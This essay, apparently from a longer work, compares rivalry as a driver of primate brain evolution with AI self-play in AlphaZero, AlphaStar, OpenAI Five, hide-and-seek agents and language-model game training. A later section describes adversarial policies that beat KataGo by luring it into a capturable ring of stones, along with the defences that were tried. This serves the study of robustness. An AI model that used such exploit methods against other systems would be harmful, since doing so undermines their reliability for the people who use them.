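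Learning from others need not involve rivalry. A young chimpanzee that learns to catch termites by watching its mother takes nothing away from her. If learning were the main benefit of a large neocortex, species with a larger one should have longer childhoods. Dunbar reports that neocortex size is indeed related to the time between weaning and adulthood, but not to the length of pregnancy or nursing. However, young primates also use those years to learn how to handle their companions, so this finding fits the other explanations too. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* treats strategic thinking and cultural learning as competing versions of the same hypothesis, and under either version brain growth could lead to further growth. A link between large brains and social life therefore does not by itself show that rivalry made brains grow.

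### The Red Queen and ecological dominance

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species have to keep evolving just to hold their place, because their competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving too. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs developed the comparison with arms races in 1979 and pointed out that a race can be lopsided. Natural selection favours speed more strongly in rabbits than in foxes, because a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal.

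Humphrey's ratchet is an arms race within one species. Any gene that helps an animal outwit its companions will also help the companions' descendants if it spreads. Average ability then rises, but the average animal gains no advantage, much as chess players who all improve together keep the same ratings.

Most arms races stall because of some outside limit. A male guppy with a larger, more colourful tail attracts more females but also more predators. The biologist Richard Alexander argued that humans largely escaped such limits once they had mastered the dangers around them, and became their "own principal hostile force of nature". Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) developed this proposal in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*. A species is ecologically dominant, in their sense, when climate, predators and hunger have less influence than other members of the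 species on which individuals reproduce.

Alliances play a large part in their account. A hunting party soon stops benefiting from extra members, but an alliance that faces other alliances benefits from growing whenever its rivals grow. Managing a larger alliance takes more social skill, and the value of that skill depends on how it compares with that of rivals rather than on a fixed standard.

If the proposal is right, brains should have grown when humans became dominant, and in rich environments that supported many people rather than in harsh ones. Flinn and colleagues tested these predictions against fossils. Upright walking came at least two million years before the first large increase in brain size, and the earliest known tools more than half a million years before it. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain of 343 to 560 cubic centimetres, compared with 600 to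 1,057 in early *Homo erectus*. By about 1.8 million years ago, when *Homo erectus* appeared, smaller teeth, more systematic tool use and the start of a wider geographical range all point to growing dominance. (*Homo erectus* was also taller, which accounts for part of the increase.)

Flinn and colleagues found no obvious relationship between climate and brain size, and brains did not suddenly grow when people began to use spears, or later bows. Both findings count against the idea that harsh conditions or hunting were the main cause of brain growth, but fossils are too few and too hard to date for a strong test.

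Theories based on hunting and foraging could also explain the timing. *Homo erectus* ate better food, including more meat, and Flinn and colleagues accept that this fits those theories as well as their own. In their account, dominance and intelligence strengthen each other, so it is hard to tell from fossils which came first.

### A simulated arms race

In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose (2006) used a computer model to test whether rivalry could produce rapid brain growth under plausible genetic assumptions. They simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals, in which males learn strategies from each other and use them in contests over mates. A male's chance of winning rises along an S-shaped curve with the difference between the total value of his strategies and that of his rival's, as in the Elo formula. Genes control how easily he learns strategies and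 how many he can hold. More of either ability makes him less likely to survive to adulthood, which represents the burden of a large brain.

At first, intelligence barely changes in the model. The ability to learn strategies and the room to store them are each useless without the other, so a male with only one is worse off than a male with neither. With realistic settings, this period typically lasts 5,000 to 25,000 generations. Once both abilities happen to persist in the population together, intelligence grows rapidly and reaches a high level within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations, or 100,000 to 200,000 years at 20 years per generation.

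The growth ends when the costs become too high. Learning ability settles at a moderate level, where the benefit of more mates balances the cost to survival. Storage capacity rises to the maximum that Gavrilets and Vose allowed, so their choice of maximum partly determines this result.

Reducing the number of females that a male who won every contest could mate with from 20 to five lowered average capacity by only about 17 per cent, from 57.0 to 47.5 out of a possible 64.

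Brains are useful only for rivalry among males in this model, so the model could not have shown that food mattered more. It does show that rivalry could have been enough, but Gavrilets and Vose do not claim to have proved that rivalry was the cause or explained why the explosion happened only in the human lineage. *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) argues that other skills could drive brain growth just as well, provided they are mentally demanding, animals learn them accurately from each other, and good learners have more offspring. Making better tools might meet these conditions without any contest.

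### Large groups or a diet of fruit?

A more direct approach is to compare living species. In 1992 Robin Dunbar proposed that the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of, and that groups above this limit become unstable and split. His later analysis of 24 species of monkeys and apes, including humans, gives

difference in log(group size) = 3.834 × difference in log(neocortex ratio)

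The neocortex ratio is the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain. The analysis compares related species or branches of the family tree, so a large family of similar species does not count as many separate pieces of evidence. In the equation, a neocortex ratio 10 per cent higher goes with groups about 44 per cent larger, and the equation explains about 40 per cent of the variation. Dunbar found no such relationship between the neocortex ratio and the share of fruit in the diet, the size of an animal's range, or how hard its food is to extract.

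For humans, the equation suggests groups of about 150, a figure known as Dunbar's number. *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans* (Dunbar, 1993) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 100 to 231. Dunbar found groups of this size in traditional societies, such as clans whose members all know each other. But people belong to families, camps, clans and tribes at the same time, and Dunbar was looking for any regular grouping near 150, so a match is weaker evidence for the equation.

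Patrik Lindenfors and two colleagues repeated the calculation in 2021 with newer data. One statistical method gave estimates of human group size between 69 and 109, and another gave 16 to 42. The 95 per cent intervals were as wide as 4 to 520, so the data do not support any particular number. In *Dunbar's number* (2011), de Ruiter, Weston and Lyon had already objected that human groups also depend on culture, including how people decide who counts as kin. These criticisms don't rule out a relationship between brain size and group size among monkeys and apes.

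Alexandra DeCasien led a 2017 study that challenged the link between social life and brain size. Her account of the research, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, describes two earlier studies that had reached opposite conclusions. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species whose groups contain several males and several females. Both counted their result as support for the social brain hypothesis, which suggests that neither was a strong test of it.

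WGBH's *What gave some primates bigger brains?* (2017) reports that DeCasien and her colleagues analysed more than 140 primate species and found that fruit eaters had about 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf eaters, after adjustment for body size and how closely the species were related. Group size and mating system did not explain the differences. For example, spider monkeys and howler monkeys both live in South American rainforests in groups of about ten, but spider monkeys, which search for ripe fruit, have larger brains than howler monkeys, which eat leaves.

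### Why the studies disagree

The answer depends partly on which behavioural data researchers use. In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, Powell, Isler and Barton ran the same analysis on two datasets of primate behaviour. In the first, larger brains were associated with larger home ranges and daytime activity. In the second, only home range was clearly associated with brain size. When they restricted both datasets to the same species and used identical brain measurements, diet was significant in the first and home range in the second.

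Group size did poorly in both. It appeared in only two of the seven best models, and only alongside home range, diet and activity period. But when Powell and colleagues limited the analysis to species whose separate brain parts are measured in an older, widely used collection, the best models did include group size. So some of the disagreement with Dunbar probably comes from which species researchers had measured.

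The disagreement is also about a small part of the variation in brain size. Body size alone explained 77 per cent of it in the first collection and 73 per cent in the second. Adding all five measures of behaviour and ecology raised these figures only to 80 and 75 per cent. Because the five measures add so little, a few misclassified diets or badly counted groups could change the result. *Whatever you want* (2019) concludes that inconsistent results are normal in this field.

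Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, changed the assumptions about how quickly brains adapt. Most earlier studies implicitly treated each species as fully suited to its present way of life. Grabowski and colleagues instead assumed that brain size moves gradually towards the best size for a species' circumstances. If α is the rate of adaptation, the time needed to cover half the distance is

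ln 2 / α

An initial analysis estimated this half-life at 67 per cent of the age of the primate family tree, or about 49 million years. The estimate is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a monkey whose ancestors switched from leaves to fruit five million years ago would still have a brain close to a leaf eater's.

The main analysis covered 128 species. Species with more complex social lives tended to have relatively larger brains, and leaf-eating species tended to have smaller ones. The best model combined diet, mating system and group size, and explained 31 per cent of the variation that body size did not explain. *Why big brains?*, published a year earlier in 2021, reached a similar conclusion. Diet appeared in every best-fitting model for primates, but two measures of social life were also related to the size of the whole brain.

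Dunbar and Susanne Shultz have defended the social explanation in several papers. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017), they acknowledge that nearly all the evidence, including their own, is correlational. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022), they reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social life was consistently related to absolute brain size and to measures of the neocortex, while diet was related to brain size relative to body size. The social and dietary explanations may therefore both be right, but about different measurements.

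More recent work has not settled the matter. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) argues that researchers should compare specific brain regions and mental skills instead of whole brains. In an earlier study of only five species by the same team, the distance an animal travelled each day had about ten times as much weight as group size. In July 2026 Dunbar reported in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* that primates tended to evolve larger bodies first and larger brains later, often beyond the size expected for the larger body. Dunbar suggests that larger brains allowed primates to live in large groups for protection against predators, and that a diet with more fruit made it possible to sustain those brains. On this view, predators were the original problem, and the difficulties of living in large groups arose from the solution.

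### What a larger brain costs

Even a perfect record of brain sizes would not show how the benefits of intelligence change as it increases. As with the managers competing for promotion, growth is worthwhile until the next small increase would lose an animal as many offspring as it adds. Where growth stops therefore depends on both the benefits and the drawbacks of a larger brain. In the invented example below, extra brain tissue helps one species to find food and another to outwit rivals. The figures are percentage changes in an animal's number of offspring.

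| Extra brain tissue | Cost | Benefit from finding food | Benefit from outwitting rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 cubic centimetres | 1 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Fifth | 5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The marginal return to intelligence falls quickly for a species that uses it to find food, but stays the same for one that uses it to outwit rivals, because the rivals keep catching up. Yet both species' brains stop growing after adding 200 cubic centimetres, when the drawbacks of another 100 would outweigh the benefits, so a biologist who measured their skulls would find no difference.

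However, the food finders end up 9 points better off (8 + 4 − 1 − 2) if there is enough food for all. The rivals end up 3 points worse off, because their gains against each other cancel out and they all bear the burden of larger brains. Gavrilets and Vose's simulated males fared much like the rivals, since their chances of survival fell significantly as intelligence spread.

If a richer diet halves the burden of brain tissue, the food finders end up with 300 extra cubic centimetres of brain and the rivals with 400, although the benefits have not changed. A link between diet and brain size can therefore arise even in a species whose intelligence is useful only against rivals.

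The fruit findings are hard to interpret. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so a good memory may help primates find it, but it also supplies more energy than leaves. DeCasien mentions both possibilities. Grabowski and colleagues think the evidence points to the energy needed to digest leaves, which may leave less for the brain, rather than to any special benefit of eating fruit. Dunbar argues that a better diet only makes a large brain possible, and that something else has to make it an advantage.

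Byrne argues that brain size relative to body size mainly shows how heavy a burden the brain is, because larger animals can more easily support a large brain. The number of brain cells and connections is probably a better guide to intelligence. An ape and a small monkey might both have brains exactly as large as expected for their bodies, but the ape would still have far more brain cells.

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner included the energy that brain tissue uses in a 2018 model of human evolution. They calculated what brain and body sizes would evolve under different mixtures of challenges, and looked for a mixture that produced the sizes seen in modern humans. The best match was 60 per cent ecological challenges that individuals faced alone, 30 per cent challenges that they faced together, and 10 per cent competition between groups. Competition between individuals appeared unimportant.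 This is strong evidence against rivalry as a cause of brain growth only if the model describes each challenge realistically, and social skill is harder to put into equations than the energy an animal gets from food.

Group size is an imperfect measure of how demanding social life is. Great apes seem better than monkeys at understanding what others know, although several monkey species live in larger groups. Some crows and parrots also do well on tests of this ability without living in large groups. Byrne, who helped to popularise the Machiavellian hypothesis, now rejects it as a complete explanation. He thinks technical skill in getting and preparing food sets apes apart.

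Studies of individual animals can measure the benefits of intelligence more directly than studies of skulls can. Byrne cites 2018 research on Australian magpies by Benjamin Ashton and colleagues, who found that birds from larger groups learned better, and that better learners tended to have greater reproductive success. Further research could test whether the cleverer magpies raise more chicks by outwitting their neighbours or by finding more food.

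## How does self-play keep producing stronger players?

In self-play, an AI system trains against copies or past versions of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. Developers can start this rivalry from scratch and record every game, whereas nobody can rerun primate evolution to find out whether rivalry alone would have enlarged brains. The best-known example of self-play is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. Jones later used the same method for Hex. AlphaZero started with only the rules and played random moves at first, yet after four hours of training it played chess better than the Stockfish engine of the time.

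### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop that starts with a neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability, p, for each possible move and a forecast of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, though both are meaningless before training.

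AlphaZero then looks ahead. In training, it followed 800 possible continuations before each move, favouring moves that the network gave a high probability, that had led to promising positions, or that it had rarely tried. The share of continuations that begin with each move, π, is usually a better guide than p because it reflects what might happen several moves later.

The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, choosing both sides' moves at random in proportion to π. The result, z, is +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for a draw. Retraining then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller across many positions:

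(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The sum runs over all possible moves a. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's internal values from growing too large.) The squared term shrinks as the network's forecasts improve, and minimising the sum pushes p towards π. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent, but 60 per cent of the continuations began with it, retraining raises the 10 per cent towards 60. The next search starts from a better guess and spends fewer continuations on bad moves, so it gives the network still better move probabilities to copy.

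AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips. In a 100-game match against the chess engine Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. It examined about 80,000 positions per second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so it had to judge positions better to make up for searching far fewer of them. With almost no changes, the same method produced a program that beat the leading engine at shogi (Japanese chess) by 90 wins to eight, with two draws.

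### An opponent of the right strength

Game results are more informative when the players are evenly matched. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so the results don't show which of the beginner's ideas were good. If a player improves by 100 Elo points, their score against a previously equal rival rises from 50 to 64 per cent, and about 50 games are enough for the gain to be twice the typical random error. Against a rival 800 points weaker, the score rises only from 99.0 to 99.4 per cent, and seeing the gain as clearly takes about 2,000 games.

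Self-play always supplies an evenly matched opponent. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) calls this a natural curriculum and contrasts it with training on a fixed task, where an agent has little left to learn once it can solve the task.

AlphaZero improves steadily partly because its opponent matches its own strength. Its search also usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network can learn from those moves whoever the opponent is. The programs that Zheng and colleagues trained on single-player video games also improved steadily, without any opponent.

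Self-play also makes progress harder to see. Both sides improve together, so developers have to test the program against older versions or outside opponents.

### Going round in circles

A program can beat its previous version every time without becoming stronger overall. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains this with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose version 1 always plays rock. Version 2 learns to beat it with paper, version 3 beats paper with scissors, and version 4 beats scissors with rock. Each version beats the one before, but version 3 would lose to version 1, and version 4 is the same as version 1.

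Training against all past versions, a method called fictitious self-play, avoids this. Suppose each new version plays the move that does best on average against all the earlier ones, and switches from the previous version's move when another is equally good. Starting from rock, the versions play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. The first 300 versions play rock 100 times, paper 101 times and scissors 99 times.

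An opponent who faces a version picked at random from those 300 can gain at most 1/300 of a point per round, even if they know the totals. The mixture is therefore close to equilibrium play, although each version is easy to beat on its own. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that such mixtures approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

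### Fewer cycles near the top

Cycles matter more at levels of skill where they are more common. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares a game to an upright spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to play extremely well and few ways to lose to everyone. In the middle, many styles of play are about equally good overall, and each does well against some and badly against others.

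Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each player could use its first stones as a code, carrying about 1,000 bits, to tell the opponent which strategy it is following. Both players then look up their two strategies in a table and play to produce the result listed there. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can arrange the strategies in a cycle. Sensible players wouldn't play this way, so the proof shows that long cycles exist among weak strategies, but not that real players run into them.

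The evidence about realistic play comes from experiments on nine games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of these games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs by varying how far each looked ahead and the random choices it made. Some of the programs tried to lose. Cycles were most common at middling skill and became rarer towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

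In simulations, small populations of learners cycled through strategies, but populations above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost every experiment. A developer therefore most needs varied opponents in the middle of training, and needs fewer later.

Some games don't follow this pattern. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and playing better requires mixing more and more plans. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that people invented Blotto to study game theory rather than for fun. People enjoy the nine games in their paper, partly because players improve with practice. It is unclear whether a price war or a military campaign would be more like chess or Blotto.

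### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Its strategies form many cycles, because each type of army is strong against some types and weak against others. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach the game's highest league, Grandmaster, without simplified rules.

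AlphaStar started by imitating people. It learned from 971,000 recorded games, which made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players before any self-play. This start mattered a great deal. In a smaller experiment, a version that used human games throughout its training reached a rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for one that never saw them. (A program that does nothing has a rating of zero.)

Vinyals and colleagues then trained 12 agents side by side in what they called a league. They regularly saved copies of each agent, and these copies stayed in the league as opponents but no longer learned.

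| Agents | Opponents | Aim | Return to the imitation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% saved players they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Beat everyone | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Main agents, current or saved | Find weaknesses in the main agents | After every saved copy |
| 6 league exploiters | All saved players | Find strategies that nobody in the league can beat | 25% chance after each saved copy |

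The exploiters serve as training partners. A main exploiter is useful even if its strategy beats only the main agents, because they then have to learn to counter it. The league saves a copy of an exploiter once it beats all its targets more than 70 per cent of the time, or when its time runs out.

Choosing saved opponents equally often would waste many games on players that an agent already beats. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the league instead chooses that opponent with a probability proportional to

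(1 − x)^k or x(1 − x)

where k controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. The next table shows what this means for an agent with three possible opponents when k is 1.

| Agent's chance of winning | Equal choice | Using 1 − x | Using x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 32% |

The main agents normally use the rule that favours the hardest opponents, so they can't ignore a rare strategy that beats them. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use x(1 − x), where x is their chance of winning, which favours opponents near their own level. In the Elo formula, an extra rating point raises the chance of winning in proportion to the same expression.

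Smaller experiments tested each part of the design. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also faced past versions, but most of what the self-play agent had forgotten was not reflected in its rating. Its win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat averaged only 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for agents that kept playing old versions.

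The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days, using 32 specialised chips for each, and produced almost 900 players. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analysed 888 of them and found that the main agents were generally stronger than the league exploiters, as we would expect if the exploiters were specialists.

The final main agents rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players on the game's public server. Opponents had little chance to study them, because the agents played anonymously and their final ratings came from only 30 further games with each of the three races. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings do not measure how easily a person could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

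### OpenAI Five and a simpler mix

OpenAI used a simpler method for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program, OpenAI Five, played against its latest version in 80 per cent of training games and against past versions in the other 20 per cent.

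Each past version i has a score, qᵢ, and the training system chooses it with a probability, pᵢ, proportional to e^(qᵢ). If there are N past versions and the current program beats version i, the score changes to

qᵢ − 0.01 / (N × pᵢ)

A version's score stays the same if the current program loses to it. Versions that the program beats easily therefore stop being chosen as opponents, while those that still give it trouble continue to be chosen. Dividing by pᵢ prevents a version from being dropped just because it plays more often.

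In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none in a Dota 2 match limited to 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, counting 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, some of them more than once.

OpenAI trained a second program for two months on the final version of the game, and this program beat OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of their games. As with chess programs, an improvement this large would barely have shown in games against people.

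### Does a program still need a league?

Later researchers have refined the league or managed without one. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* trained exploiters to pursue particular goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses. It also trained agents to model their opponents so they could respond to an opponent's strategy during a game.

Plain self-play has also reached a superhuman level in another strategy game with hidden information, the online game Generals.io. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program in seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. During two months on the public ladder, the program came first in all ten weekly rankings and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

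Those players still won 26 and 36 per cent of their games against the program. Its success shows that hidden information alone does not make a league necessary, but Generals.io is a simpler game than StarCraft II, and AlphaStar may still have needed its exploiters. Other researchers now use self-play to train language models, often on tasks with no fixed rules for deciding who has won.

### An arms race in hide-and-seek

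In board games, self-play mostly improves skill at a task that stays the same. Competing learners can also create new tasks for each other, a process called an autocurriculum. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied one in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around an area with walls, boxes and two ramps. The hiders had the first 40 per cent of each game to prepare before the seekers could move. They earned a point for each moment they were all out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite rewards, and neither side earned anything for touching the boxes or ramps.

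| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use a ramp to jump into the shelter | About 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
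| Hiders lock every box before building the shelter | Not reported |

The researchers expected the sequence to end when hiders learned to lock the ramps. They were surprised when seekers began riding on boxes, which worked only because the simulation let seekers move themselves while standing on a box they were holding. New strategies arrived at very uneven intervals. The hiders took about 10 million games to learn to counter the ramps, and the seekers then took another 270 million to overcome that defense.

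Baker and colleagues did not expect a seventh strategy, because their environment allowed only a limited range of them. Once the hiders have locked every box and ramp, the seekers have nothing left to climb or ride. Rivalry gives both sides a reason to improve, but the environment must also give them a way to do it. Fewer strategies emerged when the researchers varied the layout less from game to game, which also suggests that progress depended on the environment.

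The skills did not carry over well to other tasks either. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five tests in the same simulated world, such as counting hidden objects or putting boxes in marked places. Experience of hide-and-seek helped only slightly, and in only three of the tests.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program that has played millions of games against itself is still vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. They used KataGo, the superhuman Go program that later lost a handicap match to Shin Jinseo. They trained a new program, the attacker, only on games against a copy of KataGo that had stopped learning. The attacker could also query KataGo's network for its response to any position.

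The resulting attacker won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play much better than any human. The attacker still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and that estimate often falls only one move before the capture. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the method from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine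 extra stones at the start, although Shin had needed two extra stones to beat it by normal play.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested several defences. One came from KataGo's developers, who had begun starting a small share of its training games from positions that arise in the attack. For another, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, it learned to resist an attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat it again.

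| Defence | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice against the attack, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

All the attacks in the table use a ring of stones. A person would find the differences between them slight and each about as easy to stop as the others, but KataGo seemed to learn each variation separately. One attacker also found an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions.

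The defences helped. Each defended program almost always beat the attackers it had trained against, and new attackers won less often when the program searched further. But the attacker that won 81 per cent of its games used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the program it beat. A Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, also lost to the same kind of attack.

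Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the most likely cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may never face a threat that it misjudges, because the copy misjudges it too. AlphaStar's exploiters address this problem, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a population of agents might make Go programs more robust. But the nine rounds of attack and defence, which took a similar approach, did not protect KataGo against a newly trained attacker.

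### What a rating leaves out

No set of Elo ratings can correctly describe the attacker, KataGo and an amateur. The attacker's 97 per cent score against KataGo implies that it is about 600 points above KataGo. KataGo is far above the amateur, so the attacker should beat the amateur almost every time, but it loses. The attacker's rating would depend mainly on how often it played KataGo and how often it played people.

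Wang and colleagues present this as a challenge to the idea that cycles become rare at high levels of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues mostly compared programs that were trying to play well, or badly, against everyone, so their samples were unlikely to include one designed to beat a single opponent. Another possibility is that KataGo, although far better than any human, is still well below the narrow tip of the spinning top, since a perfect player would not lose to the attacker, whatever strategy it used.

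Ratings remain useful for predicting games between ordinary players, since few opponents can train for thousands of hours against one program. They are less useful for judging how vulnerable a strong player is to a weaker one who can study it. KataGo did not learn during the attacks, so the attacker faced a fixed problem. A program that kept learning might be harder to exploit, but both versions of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested, from December 2023 and May 2024, had trained against earlier attacks and still lost most of their games to a new attacker.

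## Does self-play also improve language models?

AlphaZero could train against itself because the rules of chess determine who has won. Most uses of a language model have no comparable rules. For example, no rule determines which of two business plans written by copies of a model is better, and a model that grades its own work may reward its own mistakes. Researchers have therefore turned to tasks whose results a computer can check: games with fixed rules, code that can be tested, and proofs that a program can verify.

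These methods differ in where the difficulty comes from. In some, the model faces an opponent that gains when the model loses. In others, one copy of the model sets problems for another and earns a reward when they are the right difficulty.

### Practising on simple games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One model played both sides. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then chose a move. After each game, training made the winning side's text more likely and the losing side's less likely.

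Some seats are better than others, such as going first in tic-tac-toe, so the method compares each result with the average for that game and seat:

advantage = result − average result for that game and seat

Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, although the training contained no maths problems. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

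| Model | Average before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

### Does the skill carry over because of the contest?

The imitation column shows that the games are useful training even without self-play, and that self-play adds to the benefit. Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model went from winning no games to winning 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play and levelled off once it had found ways to exploit Gemini. In self-play, the model's win rate against a slightly older copy of itself stayed between 50 and 53 per cent.

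In another control, training against an opponent that moved at random did not improve the model. This result matters because some Qwen models get better at maths tests even when their rewards are meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for the Llama or OLMo2 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports the same contrast between Qwen and Llama.

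The Qwen model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60 per cent of each question, it could complete 54.6 per cent of them, while Llama could complete 3.8 per cent. The result with the random opponent and the eight-point gain of Octothinker, which is built on Llama, make it less likely that meaningless rewards explain the gains from games. But the two models in the table that had already been trained to follow instructions or reason at length gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points, so part of the benefit may be good habits that other kinds of training also teach.

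One such habit is working through a problem case by case. Late in training, it appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the maths solutions, as classified by another language model. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. Self-play barely helped OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents on other tasks, but they had learned only from their simulated world. A language model has already read a great deal of mathematics, so a game may help just by changing how the model uses what it knows.

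It is less clear that the game has to be a contest. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on single-player visual games also improved maths. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained models on both cooperative and competitive games and reports that the skills they learned helped them work in teams of AI agents. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base learned from records of a search that ranked the possible moves in a game. Its average score on six maths tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6 per cent, and its win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15 to 45 per cent. A more direct test would compare self-play with the same amount of training on single-player puzzles of similar difficulty.

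### Programs that fight for memory

A language model can also take part in an arms race without learning anything. In Core War, a game from 1984, programs share a computer's memory and compete to crash each other. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify such programs, and kept the versions that fought best. This improved the programs without changing the model.

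They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Of the human programs, 96 per cent lost to or drew with at least one evolved program. But on average, each evolved program beat or drew with only 28 per cent of the human ones. Like the attacker that beat KataGo, each program was good against one opponent but poor against most others.

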